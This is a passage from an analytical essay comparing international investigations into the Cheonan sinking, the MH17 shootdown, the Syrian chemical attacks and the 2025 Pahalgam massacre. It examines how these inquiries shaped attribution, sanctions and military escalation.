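South Korea let Russia send a team of submarine and torpedo specialists, who visited in late May and took samples home. Russia never published their conclusions, but in July the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh printed what it said was a summary. According to this text, the ship touched the seabed and damaged a propeller, and an external explosion, possibly from a mine, then sank it. The torpedo parts had reportedly been in the water for more than six months. South Korean officials rejected all of these claims. An unpublished report known from a newspaper leak is poor evidence of how the ship sank, but the episode shows that giving a sceptical government access to the wreck did not win its support.

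Many South Koreans were sceptical too. In a 2010 survey by Seoul National University's Institute for Peace and Unification Studies, fewer than a third trusted the findings. The government had made this worse. It published the short statement thirteen days before local elections and released the full report only in September. The defence ministry asked the National Assembly to remove one of the experts the Assembly had recommended, who believed the ship had run aground and hit another vessel. The interior minister promised to prosecute people who spread "groundless rumors". Government auditors accused senior officers of hiding or distorting information about the night of the sinking. The civic group PSPD had many questions about the findings and wanted proof of a torpedo before anyone tried to prove North Korea's guilt.

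In a 2011 poll by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, 68 percent of South Koreans trusted the government's report. The two polls asked different questions, so they do not show exactly how much opinion changed. If it did change, the foreign experts probably did not cause it, because they had endorsed the findings before the first poll. By 2011 the public could read the full report and had seen North Korea openly shell a South Korean island.

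At the Security Council, the United States and China negotiated for a month before the members agreed on 9 July to a presidential statement, which carries less weight than a resolution. The statement, published in the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Attack on Republic of Korea Naval Ship 'Cheonan'* (2010), expressed "deep concern" in view of the South Korean-led group's finding that North Korea was responsible. It also took note of the North's reply that it "had nothing to do with the incident". It then condemned the attack without naming an attacker and called for "appropriate and peaceful measures" against "those responsible".

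The White House's *Statement on the UN Security Council Presidential Statement on the Cheonan* called the Council's text an endorsement of the findings. The Associated Press (2010) noted that the text did not identify who was responsible. *U.N. Council Condemns Korean Ship Attack* (Lauria, 2010) reported that governments from the United States to North Korea claimed a diplomatic victory. The vague wording let them all support one text while keeping their own accounts of the sinking, as Britain and Russia had done in their declaration of 1904. It may have eased the diplomatic quarrel, but the attribution remained as disputed as before.

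### Sanctions and the shelling of Yeonpyeong

South Korea waited 55 days for the finding and responded four days later, on 24 May. It halted nearly all trade with the North, stopped aid projects and new investment, banned visits and closed its waters to North Korean ships. It also resumed propaganda broadcasts and announced naval exercises with the United States. North Korea cut most remaining ties on 25 May and two days later scrapped an agreement meant to prevent accidental clashes at sea. The finding led to escalation on both sides, though neither used force.

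The Security Council praised the South's restraint, and the inquiry may have contributed to it. DVIDS's *Report Concludes North Korea Sank South Korean Ship*, an American military news report, says that the South shielded the investigators from a rush to judgment. Waiting for the findings also weakened the legal case for a strike. The United Nations Command's *Special investigation into the Korean People’s Army attack on Yeonpyeong-Do* (2010) lists timeliness among the customary requirements of self-defence, and an air raid eight weeks after the sinking would have looked more like punishment than self-defence. But South Korea had other reasons to hold back. Its capital lies within range of North Korean artillery, and a war would have been ruinous whatever the investigators found.

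The shelling of Yeonpyeong Island on 23 November 2010 offers a rough comparison, because this time nobody disputed who had attacked. South Korean marines on the island were holding a live-fire exercise that the North had warned them against that morning. North Korean shells and rockets began to land at 14:34. About 60 hit the island in the first twelve minutes, and about 90 more fell in the sea around it. The attack killed two marines and two civilians and injured 68 people. North Korea admitted firing and called it a response to shells landing in its waters.

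The marines fired back at 14:47, thirteen minutes after the first shells landed. They did not know that a navy radar station had traced those shells to Gaemeori, on the mainland, so they aimed at Mu-do, a nearby North Korean island where they already had targets set. They did not fire at Gaemeori until 15:25, and they fired 80 rounds in all. At 15:48 the South sent a message offering to stop if the North did. The Command opened its investigation on 6 December, long after the shooting had ended.

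South Korea's first response was much faster because it was certain of the culprit, but a wider war still did not follow. Since the South also limited its retaliation in this case, it is harder to credit the Cheonan inquiry with preventing a war. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers under fire can shoot back at once, whereas the submarine had gone before anyone knew to look for it.

The Command's report on the shelling of Yeonpyeong describes the North's military preparations during the week before and its warning about the exercise, but does not connect the shelling to the Cheonan inquiry or the sanctions. It therefore does not support the conclusion that the mild response to the Cheonan encouraged the North to attack again, or that the sanctions and military exercises provoked it.

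### Two inquiries into flight MH17

Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur when a missile destroyed it over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014. All 298 people on board died, about two-thirds of them Dutch. Ukrainian forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists in the area. Four days after the crash, the Security Council unanimously supported a full and independent international investigation under civil aviation rules, with Russia voting in favour.

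Under those rules Ukraine was responsible for the investigation, because the aircraft had come down on its territory. It handed the technical investigation to the Dutch Safety Board, whose task was to find the cause and help prevent a repetition. The rules exclude questions of blame. They also gave Russia, the accused state, an official representative in the inquiry and a chance to comment on the draft report, which North Korea never had in the Cheonan inquiry.

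The wreckage lay in a war zone, and Dutch teams did not begin to recover it until November. The board's final report, published on 13 October 2015, concluded that a Russian-made Buk surface-to-air missile had exploded just outside the left side of the cockpit. Investigators had found fragments from its warhead, some shaped like bow ties, in the wreckage and in the bodies of the crew. They narrowed the launch site to about 320 square kilometres of eastern Ukraine and left the exact location to the criminal inquiry. They also faulted Ukraine for failing to close its airspace over the fighting, which made the report harder to dismiss as advocacy for Ukraine.

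A Joint Investigation Team of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine ran the criminal inquiry. Malaysia joined somewhat later, and Russia was not a member. In September 2016 the team announced its findings, based on intercepted calls, photographs, videos and witnesses. It concluded that the missile had been fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist-held territory, and that the launcher had been brought from Russia and taken back afterwards. In May 2018 the team traced the launcher to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

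Russia rejected these findings, but its account kept changing. In July 2014 its defence ministry pointed to a Ukrainian fighter jet near the airliner. In 2015 the Russian company that makes the Buk agreed that a Buk missile had brought the airliner down, but placed the launch near Zaroshchenske, which it said Ukrainian forces had held. In 2018 the ministry produced documents that it said showed the missile had been sent to a unit in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. The technical findings had some effect, since the company and the ministry both accepted the type of weapon and disputed only where it had come from and who had fired it.

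### The vetoed tribunal and the later rulings

The five countries on the Joint Investigation Team wanted the Security Council to create an international criminal tribunal. On 29 July 2015 eleven members voted for the proposal, China, Angola and Venezuela abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Russia argued that the proposal was premature and the investigation was not impartial. Neither inquiry had yet published its main conclusions, so the Council was in effect voting on whether to bind Russia to a court before there was a public case against it.

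The Netherlands prosecuted four men in its own courts instead. On 17 November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted two Russians, Igor Girkin and Sergey Dubinskiy, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko, of murder and of causing the crash, and sentenced them in their absence to life imprisonment. It acquitted a third Russian, Oleg Pulatov, the only defendant who had sent lawyers, because it could not establish that he had contributed to the launch. The judges did not determine who had launched the missile. They accepted that the missile crew might have mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but held that this did not excuse the men who had arranged for the missile.

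The ruling on state responsibility came last, on 12 May 2025, when the 36-government Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken the treaty rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between governments. Russia had walked out of the proceedings in 2024, and it appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025.

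On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the destruction of the aircraft. The judges considered Russia responsible for the actions of both the separatists and its own soldiers, so they did not need to decide which of them had fired. Russia had already left the court's system, and the Kremlin called the judgment null and void.

### What the foreign partners added

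Foreign members mattered most to governments that were already inclined to believe the injured side. In a statement that the OSCE (2010) circulated a week after the Cheonan finding, South Korea noted that the experts came from OSCE member or partner countries. Allied governments could then rely on their own specialists, rather than on South Korea, when they condemned North Korea. China and Russia had nobody on the team and reserved judgment.

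Partners from outside an alliance ought to persuade a wider audience, but only if they have seen the evidence and support the conclusion. Sweden was not named in the group that worked on the intelligence about the Cheonan. Malaysia, which was friendly with both Russia and the West, was a full member of the MH17 team, but in 2019 its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed the charges against the four suspects as politically motivated. Ukraine's membership gave the team access to witnesses and intercepted calls, but it also gave Russia an easy objection, because Ukraine was at war with the separatists and was itself a suspect in Russia's account.

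The partnership probably mattered more in court. Defence lawyers challenged the MH17 evidence at the trial in The Hague, and the judges had to explain in public why they believed it. The Cheonan evidence never faced a comparable test. This kind of scrutiny can persuade people who distrust the investigators, but it came eight years after the crash, too late to affect the decisions of 2014.

The day after MH17 crashed, Australia's prime minister, Tony Abbott, told parliament that Russian-backed rebels appeared to have fired the missile. The United States had already imposed sanctions on large Russian banks, energy companies and arms makers the day before the crash, over the war in Ukraine. On 29 July European Union governments agreed on their own restrictions on Russian finance, arms and oil technology, six weeks before the Dutch Safety Board published its preliminary report. The crash hastened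 the European sanctions, but the inquiries neither delayed nor justified them. From 2015 the EU tied their renewal to the Minsk ceasefire agreements rather than to the findings on MH17.

The inquiries restrained what the Dutch government said. It waited until 25 May 2018, the day after investigators named the Russian brigade, to hold Russia legally responsible. It then sought talks with Moscow, which Russia broke off in 2020. The only military step the Dutch seriously considered was an armed mission to secure the crash site, which Prime Minister Mark Rutte dropped ten days after the crash because the troops might have been drawn into the war.

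## Chemical attacks in Syria: air strikes before the findings

European governments imposed sanctions over flight MH17 before the investigators had reported. In Syria the United States went further and twice fired missiles before inspectors could report on a poison gas attack. Inspectors reached Ghouta within days of the attack there in 2013, and no foreign government launched strikes in response. In 2017 the United States struck a Syrian airbase three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, before any inspectors had reached the town. In 2018 it struck again after the attack on Douma, a week before inspectors reached the site. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility for all three gas attacks, and Russia, its main ally, supported the denials.

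| Step | Ghouta | Khan Shaykhun | Douma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 21 August 2013 | 4 April 2017 | 7 April 2018 |
| United States blames Syria's government | By 30 August 2013 | 4 April 2017 | 8 April 2018 |
| Inspectors reach the site | 26 August 2013 | Not before the reports | 21 April 2018 |
| Strike (Syrian date) | None | 7 April 2017 | 14 April 2018 |
| Inspectors' report on use | 16 September 2013 | 30 June 2017 | 1 March 2019 |
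| Investigators' report on the culprit | None | 26 October 2017 | 27 January 2023 |

The inquiries also had different mandates. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, has run a Fact-Finding Mission in Syria since 2014. The mission can determine whether somebody used a chemical weapon, but not who did. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW and the UN ran from 2015 to 2017, could name those responsible, and so can the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in 2019.

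### Ghouta: inspectors already in Damascus

Rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit the Damascus suburbs known as Ghouta early on 21 August 2013 and killed hundreds of people. A UN team had arrived in the city three days earlier to investigate older allegations. The United Nations (2013) reports that the government and the rebels agreed to stop fighting for five hours a day from 26 to 29 August so that the inspectors could reach the site. A sniper shot at the convoy on the first day, and the team spent only seven and a half hours in the affected suburbs.

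In that time the inspectors took statements from more than fifty survivors and medical workers and collected 30 samples at and around the rocket sites. Local medics drew blood, urine and hair from 34 patients while inspectors watched. The team kept a chain of custody, a record of who held each sample and when, so that others could check that nobody had tampered with the samples. Inspectors sealed the samples and held them until handing them to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport on 31 August, with Syrian representatives present.

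The laboratories found sarin or related chemicals in most of the samples from the sites. The inspectors called their results "clear and convincing evidence" that somebody had used sarin rockets, but their mandate did not allow them to say who. An appendix gave the directions from which some rockets had come, and Human Rights Watch used these to trace the rockets back to a Syrian army base. Other analysts later calculated that the larger type of rocket could not have flown that far. Both sides could use the inspectors' published measurements to argue about blame.

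American strikes seemed imminent in the last days of August. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against supporting military action in principle, after the opposition asked to wait for the inspectors' findings. The next day the United States published its own assessment, which blamed the Syrian government. On 31 August the inspectors left Syria, and President Barack Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress. Congress had not voted when Russia proposed on 9 September that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The United States and Russia agreed on terms on 14 September, two days before the UN published the inspectors' report.

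The finding therefore came too late to explain the deal. The inspectors' presence had more effect. Obama said in a 2016 interview that he could not risk a strike while they were still on the ground, though he also cited the British vote. Their presence explains at most the first ten days of delay. After that, Obama faced a reluctant Congress, and Syria gave up its weapons because it feared a strike, not because of the inspectors' findings. The narrow mandate may have made the bargain easier, since Syria and Russia could accept disarmament without conceding that the government had used the weapons.

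### Khan Shaykhun: a strike after three days

Sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria, on the morning of 4 April 2017. President Donald Trump blamed the Syrian government that day. Early on 7 April, American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase, which US officials had identified as the source of the attack. The OPCW's inquiry had barely started. According to OPCW (2017), its Fact-Finding Mission made a preliminary assessment after the first media reports and then received a mandate to gather facts.

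At the end of June, that mission confirmed that sarin or a similar substance had been used, and the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism began investigating who had released it. The Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) explains how its staff worked without visiting the town. The Nusra Front, a jihadist group, controlled the area, and the crater from which the sarin spread had been filled with concrete, so the panel in charge decided that what staff might learn from a visit did not justify the danger.

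The investigators relied on witnesses, satellite images, laboratory tests, and photographs and videos that forensic institutes had checked for manipulation. Two witnesses filmed explosions over the town from different angles. The institutes dated both videos to between 6:42 and 6:52 that morning and heard an aircraft in each. The crater does not appear in a satellite image from the day before.

Syria claimed that someone had staged the attack by exploding up to ten kilograms of TNT beside a 25-litre container of sarin on the road. Independent experts thought this unlikely because such a charge would have done far more damage nearby. A metal cabinet a few metres away had no significant holes. A large piece of metal, apparently the casing of a bomb, was also buried deep in the crater. The experts concluded that a heavy object had probably hit the road at high speed, as a bomb from an aircraft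 would.

Chemical analysis linked the sarin to the Syrian government. When Syria gave up its stockpile under the 2013 deal, the OPCW kept samples of methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), an ingredient in Syria's sarin. At the investigators' request, a laboratory compared the impurities in five of these samples with those in soil from Khan Shaykhun. All of them contained a compound that forms when DF is made with hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas whose use requires an industrial process. Other impurities also matched. The investigators concluded that the sarin had most likely come from the Syrian stock, but noted that this did not show who had released it. Although the 2013 deal had left the question of blame open, the samples kept under it were some of the best evidence for deciding that question in 2017.

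The government cooperated with the investigators more than it did later. It handed over flight logs and let them visit Shayrat in October and interview a pilot, who said he had come no closer to the town than seven to nine kilometres. A weapons expert advised that a bomb released at that distance could still reach the town, depending on the plane's height, speed and course. The government had said publicly in April that its air force bombed the town with ordinary bombs around noon, but an air force representative told the investigators that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

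Some of the evidence against Syria was poor. Unidentified people had collected the bomb fragments without a chain of custody, so the investigators gave them less weight. One patient's blood tested negative for sarin but their urine tested positive, a result that medical experts considered impossible and attributed to contamination. Hospital records listed 57 patients as admitted before the attack. The investigators did not look into this and could not say whether it reflected staging or bad record-keeping in the chaos. They should have investigated, because the records bore directly on Syria's claim that the attack was staged.

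The investigators nevertheless said they were "confident" that Syria was responsible. They rated the evidence "sufficient", the lowest of the three grades at which the Mechanism would name a culprit. The crater and the chemical evidence make Syrian responsibility much more likely than a staged attack. In the same report, the investigators blamed the Islamic State group (ISIL) for a mustard gas attack on another town, which makes it harder to claim that they were working only against Assad.

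The report gave less support to the choice of target. More than six months after the strike, the inquiry agreed with the United States about which government was responsible, but the Mechanism's head told the Security Council that it could not establish with certainty that the aircraft had taken off from Shayrat, the base the missiles hit (UN News, *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons*, 2017).

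### How Russia ended the Mechanism

Russia had voted to create the Mechanism in 2015 and to renew it in 2016. On 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report, it vetoed another one-year extension, arguing that the Council should read the report first. Syria rejected the report the day after it came out. *Syria rejects report of OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2017), by the Syrian state news agency SANA, quotes the foreign ministry's claim that the investigators had followed instructions from the United States and other Western countries.

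Russia complained more specifically that the investigators had not gone to Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples when they visited Shayrat. The investigators explained that the airbase covered about ten square kilometres, so they had little chance of finding traces of a single chemical bomb without knowing where to look. Their decision was scientifically reasonable, since sampling would probably have found nothing, but it hurt them politically because it gave Russia an objection that anyone could understand.

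Russia vetoed another renewal on 16 November and a 30-day extension the next day, so the Mechanism closed. No body with the Security Council's backing could then name culprits, although a separate UN human rights commission still could and had blamed the Syrian air force for the Khan Shaykhun attack that September. The Fact-Finding Mission continued under its narrower mandate.

### Douma: strikes while the inspectors were on their way

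On the evening of 7 April 2018, as government forces were retaking the Damascus suburb of Douma, chlorine killed 43 people in an apartment building, OPCW (2023) later found. The OPCW decided on 10 April to send its Fact-Finding Mission, according to notices on its *Douma* page. On the same day, Russia vetoed an American proposal for a new body that could name those responsible. Early on 14 April, while the OPCW was still deploying its team, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme.

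The British prime minister, Theresa May, defended her decision in parliament two days later by saying that the inspectors could not have assigned responsibility even if they had reached Douma, because Russia had vetoed the Mechanism's renewal. She could not have made this argument if the Mechanism had survived, so the veto had removed one of the better reasons for Russia's opponents to wait. The strikes might have gone ahead even with the Mechanism in place, since the United States had attacked Shayrat while it was still operating.

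The inspectors reached the site two weeks after the attack. Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019) reproduces a briefing in which the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, attributed the delay to security. The Arms Control Association, in *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame*, suspected that Russia and Syria had tried to impede the inquiry. Both explanations may be right, because Russian and Syrian forces controlled the area and therefore much of its security.

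Physical access made the evidence easier to defend than at Khan Shaykhun. The inspectors took all the environmental samples themselves while Syrian representatives watched. The medical evidence was weaker. OPCW (2019), a written reply to Syrian and Russian objections, reports that the team drew four of the eleven blood plasma samples and received the other seven from witnesses. The team could establish a chain of custody for those seven only from when it received them. It considered exhuming bodies but did not do so because so much time had passed.

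The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), issued on 1 March, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* noted that the mission found no evidence of a nerve agent. On the day of the strikes, American officials had said they had information pointing to sarin as well as chlorine. The mission's findings did not support the sarin claim, but the allies had acted on it long before the report was issued.

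Russia said it did not question the inspectors' competence, but it called some conclusions probabilistic and inconsistent. It complained that the OPCW had divided the samples in the Netherlands and given Syria its share only under pressure, six months after the fieldwork. Syria asked how a cylinder could fall through a roof and land on a bed without destroying it. The OPCW replied that three sets of calculations by independent experts fitted the damage. In the experts' view, the cylinder lost speed when it broke through the ceiling and hit the floor, then moved onto the bed.

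### The dissenting inspectors

Two former OPCW officials also disagreed with the findings. In May 2019 a website published an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an inspector who had helped the Douma team. He thought it more probable that the two cylinders had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would mean the attack was staged. A second inspector complained that managers' edits to the interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine. In January 2020 Henderson presented his case by video at an informal meeting of Security Council members convened by Russia. The Russian Federation's *United Nations Security Council Arria-Formula Meeting* (2020) summarises the meeting.

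The OPCW replied formally on 6 February. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) sets out what outside investigators learned from 29 interviews, emails and other records, and refers to the men only as Inspectors A and B. Inspector A had taken measurements at one location but was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission. He had ignored an instruction not to contact outside experts and had given confidential files to university professors. Inspector B had never left the team's command post in Damascus. He agreed in writing to the published interim report and left the organisation about six months before the final one.

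Neither man cooperated with the investigators, who concluded that both had breached confidentiality but could not prove that either had given the assessment to the website. The OPCW added that the two had not seen much of the evidence because most of the analysis took place after they had stopped working on the case.

The last point weakens the dissenters' broader claims but not Henderson's engineering argument, because he could have been right about a hole in a roof without seeing the later witness statements. The OPCW's main public response was a report on breaches of confidentiality, which left some readers thinking that it was avoiding the technical dispute. It gave a stronger answer in 2023, when experts new to the case simulated almost 80,000 trajectories for the cylinders and two outside institutions carried out drop tests. The results supported the view that the cylinders were dropped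 from the air.

### A new team without a veto

On 27 June 2018 the members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. No member has a veto. Russia objected that the decision exceeded the OPCW's powers, and repeated the objection in February 2022 when the new Investigation and Identification Team asked it for information on Douma.

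The team's first report, OPCW (2020), examined three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017 and blamed the Syrian air force for all of them. A year later the team blamed the air force for dropping chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018, an attack that left 12 people with symptoms, according to Al-Monitor's *Probe finds Syrian air force likely used chlorine 2018 attack* (2021). Days later, in April 2021, the treaty's members suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW. In 2024 the team blamed ISIL for a 2015 mustard gas attack on the town of Marea.

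The Syrian government refused to let the team visit Douma. It had promised in 2018 to store the two cylinders securely, but in July 2021 it told the OPCW that an Israeli air raid had destroyed them. The team could still use the samples from 2018, 66 witness statements and more than 19,000 files. It tested the theories that someone had brought in bodies or contaminated the rooms with household bleach, and found nothing concrete to support them.

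In January 2023 the team concluded that at least one Syrian helicopter from Dumayr airbase had dropped both cylinders. Dumayr was not among the three targets the allies had listed in 2018. The team, like the Fact-Finding Mission, required only "reasonable grounds", the usual standard for commissions of inquiry. The UN inspectors at Ghouta had met a higher standard, but on the easier question of whether anyone had used sarin.

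The inquiries' evidence indicates that the governments that struck in 2017 and 2018 blamed the right party. This gives some support to acting early, but it does not explain why the strikes did not lead to a wider war. Those governments chose a few targets, tried to avoid Russian casualties and kept military channels to Russia open. Russia suspended an air-safety agreement with the United States after the 2017 strike but did not retaliate with force. The inquiries had not yet reported when the strikes took place, so their findings cannot have limited the violence. The later findings did not lead to more strikes, and their clearest effect was the vote to suspend Syria's rights.

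### Access after the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began visiting suspected weapons sites the next month. Their immediate concern was what remained of the chemical weapons programme.

Early in 2025, medics who had treated victims in Douma told the news agency AFP that security officials had forced them to deny a chemical attack. By then they had a motive to please Syria's new rulers, but the Investigation and Identification Team had already received reliable indications of threats against medical staff while Assad was in power. The medics' accounts also weaken the testimony of the witnesses whom Russia and Syria brought to The Hague in 2018 to dispute the attack.

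Investigators given access now could not recover the cylinders, and years of repairs and weather have probably reduced the evidence left in the buildings. Military records would be more useful if they survive. Logs from Dumayr could confirm or contradict the finding about the helicopter. Written orders could help show whether the attack was ordered through the chain of command or carried out by a rogue unit acting alone, both of which the team considered possible when it began its work on Douma.

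## Pahalgam 2025: an offer of a neutral inquiry refused

When the United States struck Syria in 2017 and 2018, inspectors had at least begun work on the gas attacks. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days over a massacre that no neutral body had started to investigate. Eleven days before the first Indian strikes, Pakistan, the accused state, had offered to take part in a neutral inquiry, but India refused.

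### From the massacre to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 25 tourists and a local pony operator in a meadow near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-administered Kashmir. Most of the dead were Hindus. India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947. *India-Pakistan* (2025), a briefing by the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group, calls the attack the deadliest on civilians in the region in over two decades.

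The Resistance Front (TRF), a fairly new militant group, claimed the attack that day and published a photograph of the site. It repeated the claim on 23 April and withdrew it on 26 April, according to United Nations (2025), a report by the experts who monitor UN sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State. India regards TRF as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba (LeT), a jihadist group based in Pakistan and under UN sanctions. Indian officials said TRF had withdrawn the claim only after its handlers across the border realised how serious the attack was. No other group claimed the attack.

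India punished Pakistan without waiting for an investigation. On 23 April it reduced diplomatic ties, closed the only border crossing and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides six rivers between the two countries. The next day Pakistan denied any involvement, took similar diplomatic and border measures, and warned that diverting its water would be an "Act of War". Gulf Today's *Pakistan ready for 'neutral probe' into Kashmir attack after India threats* (2025) reported that Indian police issued wanted posters for two Pakistanis and an Indian, whom they described as LeT members.

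Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, told army cadets on 26 April that Pakistan was "open to participating in any neutral, transparent and credible ...", according to Dawn's *PM Shehbaz says Pakistan open to 'neutral, transparent' probe into Pahalgam attack* (2025). His interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, spoke of neutral people from a third country, as The Arunachal Times' *Pakistan offers to join 'neutral, transparent' probe in Pahalgam terror attack* reports.

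Three days later India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, left it to the armed forces to decide how to respond. That same day, the UN secretary-general telephoned Sharif and India's foreign minister. He stressed the importance of pursuing justice "through lawful means", according to the United Nations' *Readout of the Secretary-General's telephone calls* (2025).

Early on 7 May India fired missiles at nine sites it described as terrorist camps. Some were in Muridke and Bahawalpur, the towns where LeT and another jihadist group, Jaish-e-Mohammed, have their headquarters. India said it had killed 100 terrorists and avoided military targets. Pakistan said India had hit six places and killed 37 civilians, and that its own air force had shot down several Indian jets.

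Both countries then used drones, missiles and artillery. On 9 and 10 May they attacked each other's air bases, each saying that the other had escalated first. India's targets included the Nur Khan base in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's military has its headquarters. On the evening of 10 May President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire, which the United States, Britain and the Gulf states had urged both sides to accept. Crisis Group estimates that about 70 soldiers and civilians died, a figure that does not cover militants killed by India.

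### India's reasons for refusing

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, explained the refusal at length on 8 May, after the fighting had begun. In the Ministry of External Affairs' *Foreign Secretary's Statement* (2025), he relied mainly on what had happened after two earlier attacks.

In November 2008 gunmen attacked Mumbai, and Indian forces captured one alive, a Pakistani member of LeT. Misri said that India gave Pakistan extensive evidence and that the Pakistani authorities opened cases but then stonewalled every effort to move them forward. After militants attacked an Indian air base at Pathankot in January 2016, India let a Pakistani team visit the site and handed over call records, DNA data, the attackers' addresses and evidence against officials of Jaish-e-Mohammed. According to Misri, nothing came of this either.

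He concluded that the new offer was a delaying tactic. He added that Pakistan used Indian evidence to cover its tracks and to defend the men India was looking for, so cooperation could do harm. He also said Pakistan had claimed that the wanted militant Sajid Mir was dead, then arrested him under foreign pressure.

This is one government's account, given during a war, and Pakistan would dispute much of it. India's distrust was still reasonable. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, paraphrased Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, as admitting on the day before Sharif's speech that Pakistan had funded and backed terrorist groups.

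But Misri's examples don't quite fit Sharif's offer of a neutral investigation. After Mumbai and Pathankot, India gave evidence to Pakistani investigators and relied on Pakistan to prosecute. Misri answered Sharif as if he had proposed another joint investigation. The earlier cases are good evidence that Pakistan would not punish anyone an inquiry named, but weaker evidence that neutral investigators would have failed to find out who did it. Neutral investigators would still have needed Pakistan's help to question suspects there.

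Misri also argued that India could not wait. At a briefing on the morning of the strikes, he said that intelligence pointed to further attacks and that India therefore had to deter and pre-empt them (Embassy of India, Hanoi, *Press Briefing by India's Foreign Secretary*, 2025). He gave no details. If the warning was sound, it was a strong reason not to wait months for a report, but outsiders could not check it.

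India probably had other reasons that Misri left out. In the 1972 Simla Agreement, the two countries promised to settle their disputes, including Kashmir, between themselves, and a third-country inquiry there would have weakened that principle. An inquiry would also have treated India and Pakistan as equals, when India saw itself as the victim and Pakistan as the culprit. And if a commission had reported that it could not tell who sent the gunmen, India would have found it harder to justify a strike than if it had never agreed to an inquiry.

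### What Pakistan stood to gain

Sharif called the accusation part of a "perpetual blame game" and presented the offer as what a responsible country would do. If his government had nothing to do with the attack, an independent finding was its best chance of clearing its name, because few governments would take its word over India's.

The offer would also have been useful to a guilty government. Pakistan said it had credible evidence that India was planning an attack, and even a few weeks of talks about investigators could have postponed it and given foreign governments longer to press India for restraint. Sharif's wording also committed him to little, because it did not specify who would investigate, what they could examine or whether they could work inside Pakistan, where India said the planners were.

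Pakistan also had nothing to lose from the offer if India refused, as it could expect. It has since made use of the refusal. Dawn's *Pakistan counters Indian claims over Pahalgam attack in Geneva* reports that Pakistan's representative told the UN Human Rights Council that India had blamed Pakistan without evidence and dismissed calls for an impartial investigation. South Korea had given North Korea a similar argument by turning away North Korean inspectors after the Cheonan sank.

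TRF withdrew its claim of responsibility on the day that Sharif spoke. The shared date does not prove a coordinated effort to obscure who was to blame, but there may have been one, and an Indian official could easily see one.

### Whether an inquiry could have bought time

India waited 15 days before it struck, which was enough time to agree on an inquiry. In 1904, Britain and Russia agreed in principle on theirs in about a week. Modi's government was under intense public pressure to use force, and an inquiry with a fixed deadline would have given it something to offer the public if it held back.

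An inquiry would not have had time to reach a finding. Indian security forces did not kill the three men they identified as the gunmen until 28 July, and the phones they recovered provided much of the evidence that India later cited. A commission that started work at the end of April would have lacked that evidence for three months. Even with it, India's own investigators took nearly eight months to file charges. An inquiry could have prevented fighting only if India had agreed to refrain from military action for most of the year, or if anger had subsided long before the report came out.

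India was probably right that Pakistan wanted delay. But delay can also help prevent a war, so a self-interested offer may be worth accepting if the accused can do little damage in the meantime. Another month of argument over procedure would have given militants time to leave their camps, but they had already had two weeks of open threats in which to do so, and Pakistan's forces were on high alert, so India would probably have lost little surprise. The possible attacks that Misri mentioned were a more serious risk of waiting.

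India could have tested Pakistan's offer by accepting it on conditions. It might have demanded named investigators from countries both sides trusted, access to particular suspects in Pakistan within days, and a short deadline, while keeping its right to respond to any new attack. If Pakistan had refused, its offer would have looked insincere to the governments it was trying to impress. If it had agreed, India would have gained access it did not get after Mumbai. India is not publicly known to have made such a counter-offer.

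An inquiry probably would not have prevented the strikes altogether, because India wanted more than the names of the gunmen. It had suspended the water treaty until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism, and senior officials described the strikes as a response to attacks going back to 2001. As with the Maine and Cuba, no report on one incident could have settled the larger dispute. An agreement to hold an inquiry could plausibly have delayed the strikes by some weeks at most, while foreign governments lobbied both sides. Those governments ended the fighting in May without any finding about who had attacked Pahalgam.

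### What later evidence showed about the culprits

India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) filed its first charges on 15 December 2025. Hindustan Times' *Pahalgam terror attack* reports that the 1,597-page document charges LeT and TRF as an organisation, along with six men. Three are the dead gunmen, whom it describes as Pakistanis. The fourth is Sajid Jatt, a TRF commander in Pakistan who allegedly directed them, and the other two are local residents accused of sheltering them. The police posters of April 2025 had shown two Pakistanis and an Indian, so India's account of the gunmen had changed, and India had attacked Pakistan before settling who they were.

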